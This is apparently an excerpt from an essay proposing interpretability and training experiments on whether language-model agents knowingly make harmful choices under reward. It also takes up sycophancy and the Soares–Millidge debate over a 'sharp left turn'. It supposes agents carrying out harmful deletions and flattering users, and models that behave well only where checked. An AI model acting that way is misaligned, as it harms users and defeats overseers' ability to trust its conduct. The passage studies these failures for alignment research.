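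The inference would gain support if the probe became more accurate with size, the larger models also gave the right verdict when asked, and the rate of harmful choices at a given reward did not fall. It would gain more if erasing the representation of harm left the choices unchanged, because that would mean the representation did not affect them. It would lose support if the choices followed the probe more closely in larger models, or if erasing the representation made the agent behave worse, because either result would mean the represented value influenced the choices. Pandey got a result of this kind for factual errors by silencing attention heads in Gemma-2-2B. The inference would also lose support if changing the threshold or giving the agent time to reason made most of the harmful choices disappear.

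The reward might instead change the hidden states so that the probe no longer classified the deletion as harmful. User pressure had a similar effect in the example from *Not Just RLHF*. If the reward did this, there would be no gap between representation and action, because the representation itself would be wrong.

Training experiments could show how easily a model can be taught to act on a value it already represents. Pandey's fine-tuning made Mistral-7B much less sycophantic while hardly changing the internal signal. If brief training just as easily stopped a model from making choices it already represents as harmful, that would favor Millidge's view, but it would not show that the change would last in unfamiliar situations. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* similarly distinguishes models that behave well where people can check from models that behave well for the right reasons,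 which are the ones we could trust elsewhere.

Researchers can test a limited version of that question by teaching a model both a skill and a rule of conduct, then testing it in settings less and less like its training. If the skill held up while the conduct got worse, the result would fit Soares's claim, and the reverse would fit Millidge's. Soares might not accept even a good result, since he expects the failure only once a system's abilities extend far beyond its training. He writes that he could change his mind if he saw a technical understanding of intelligence that undermined his model, or perhaps if he saw AI systems pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn.
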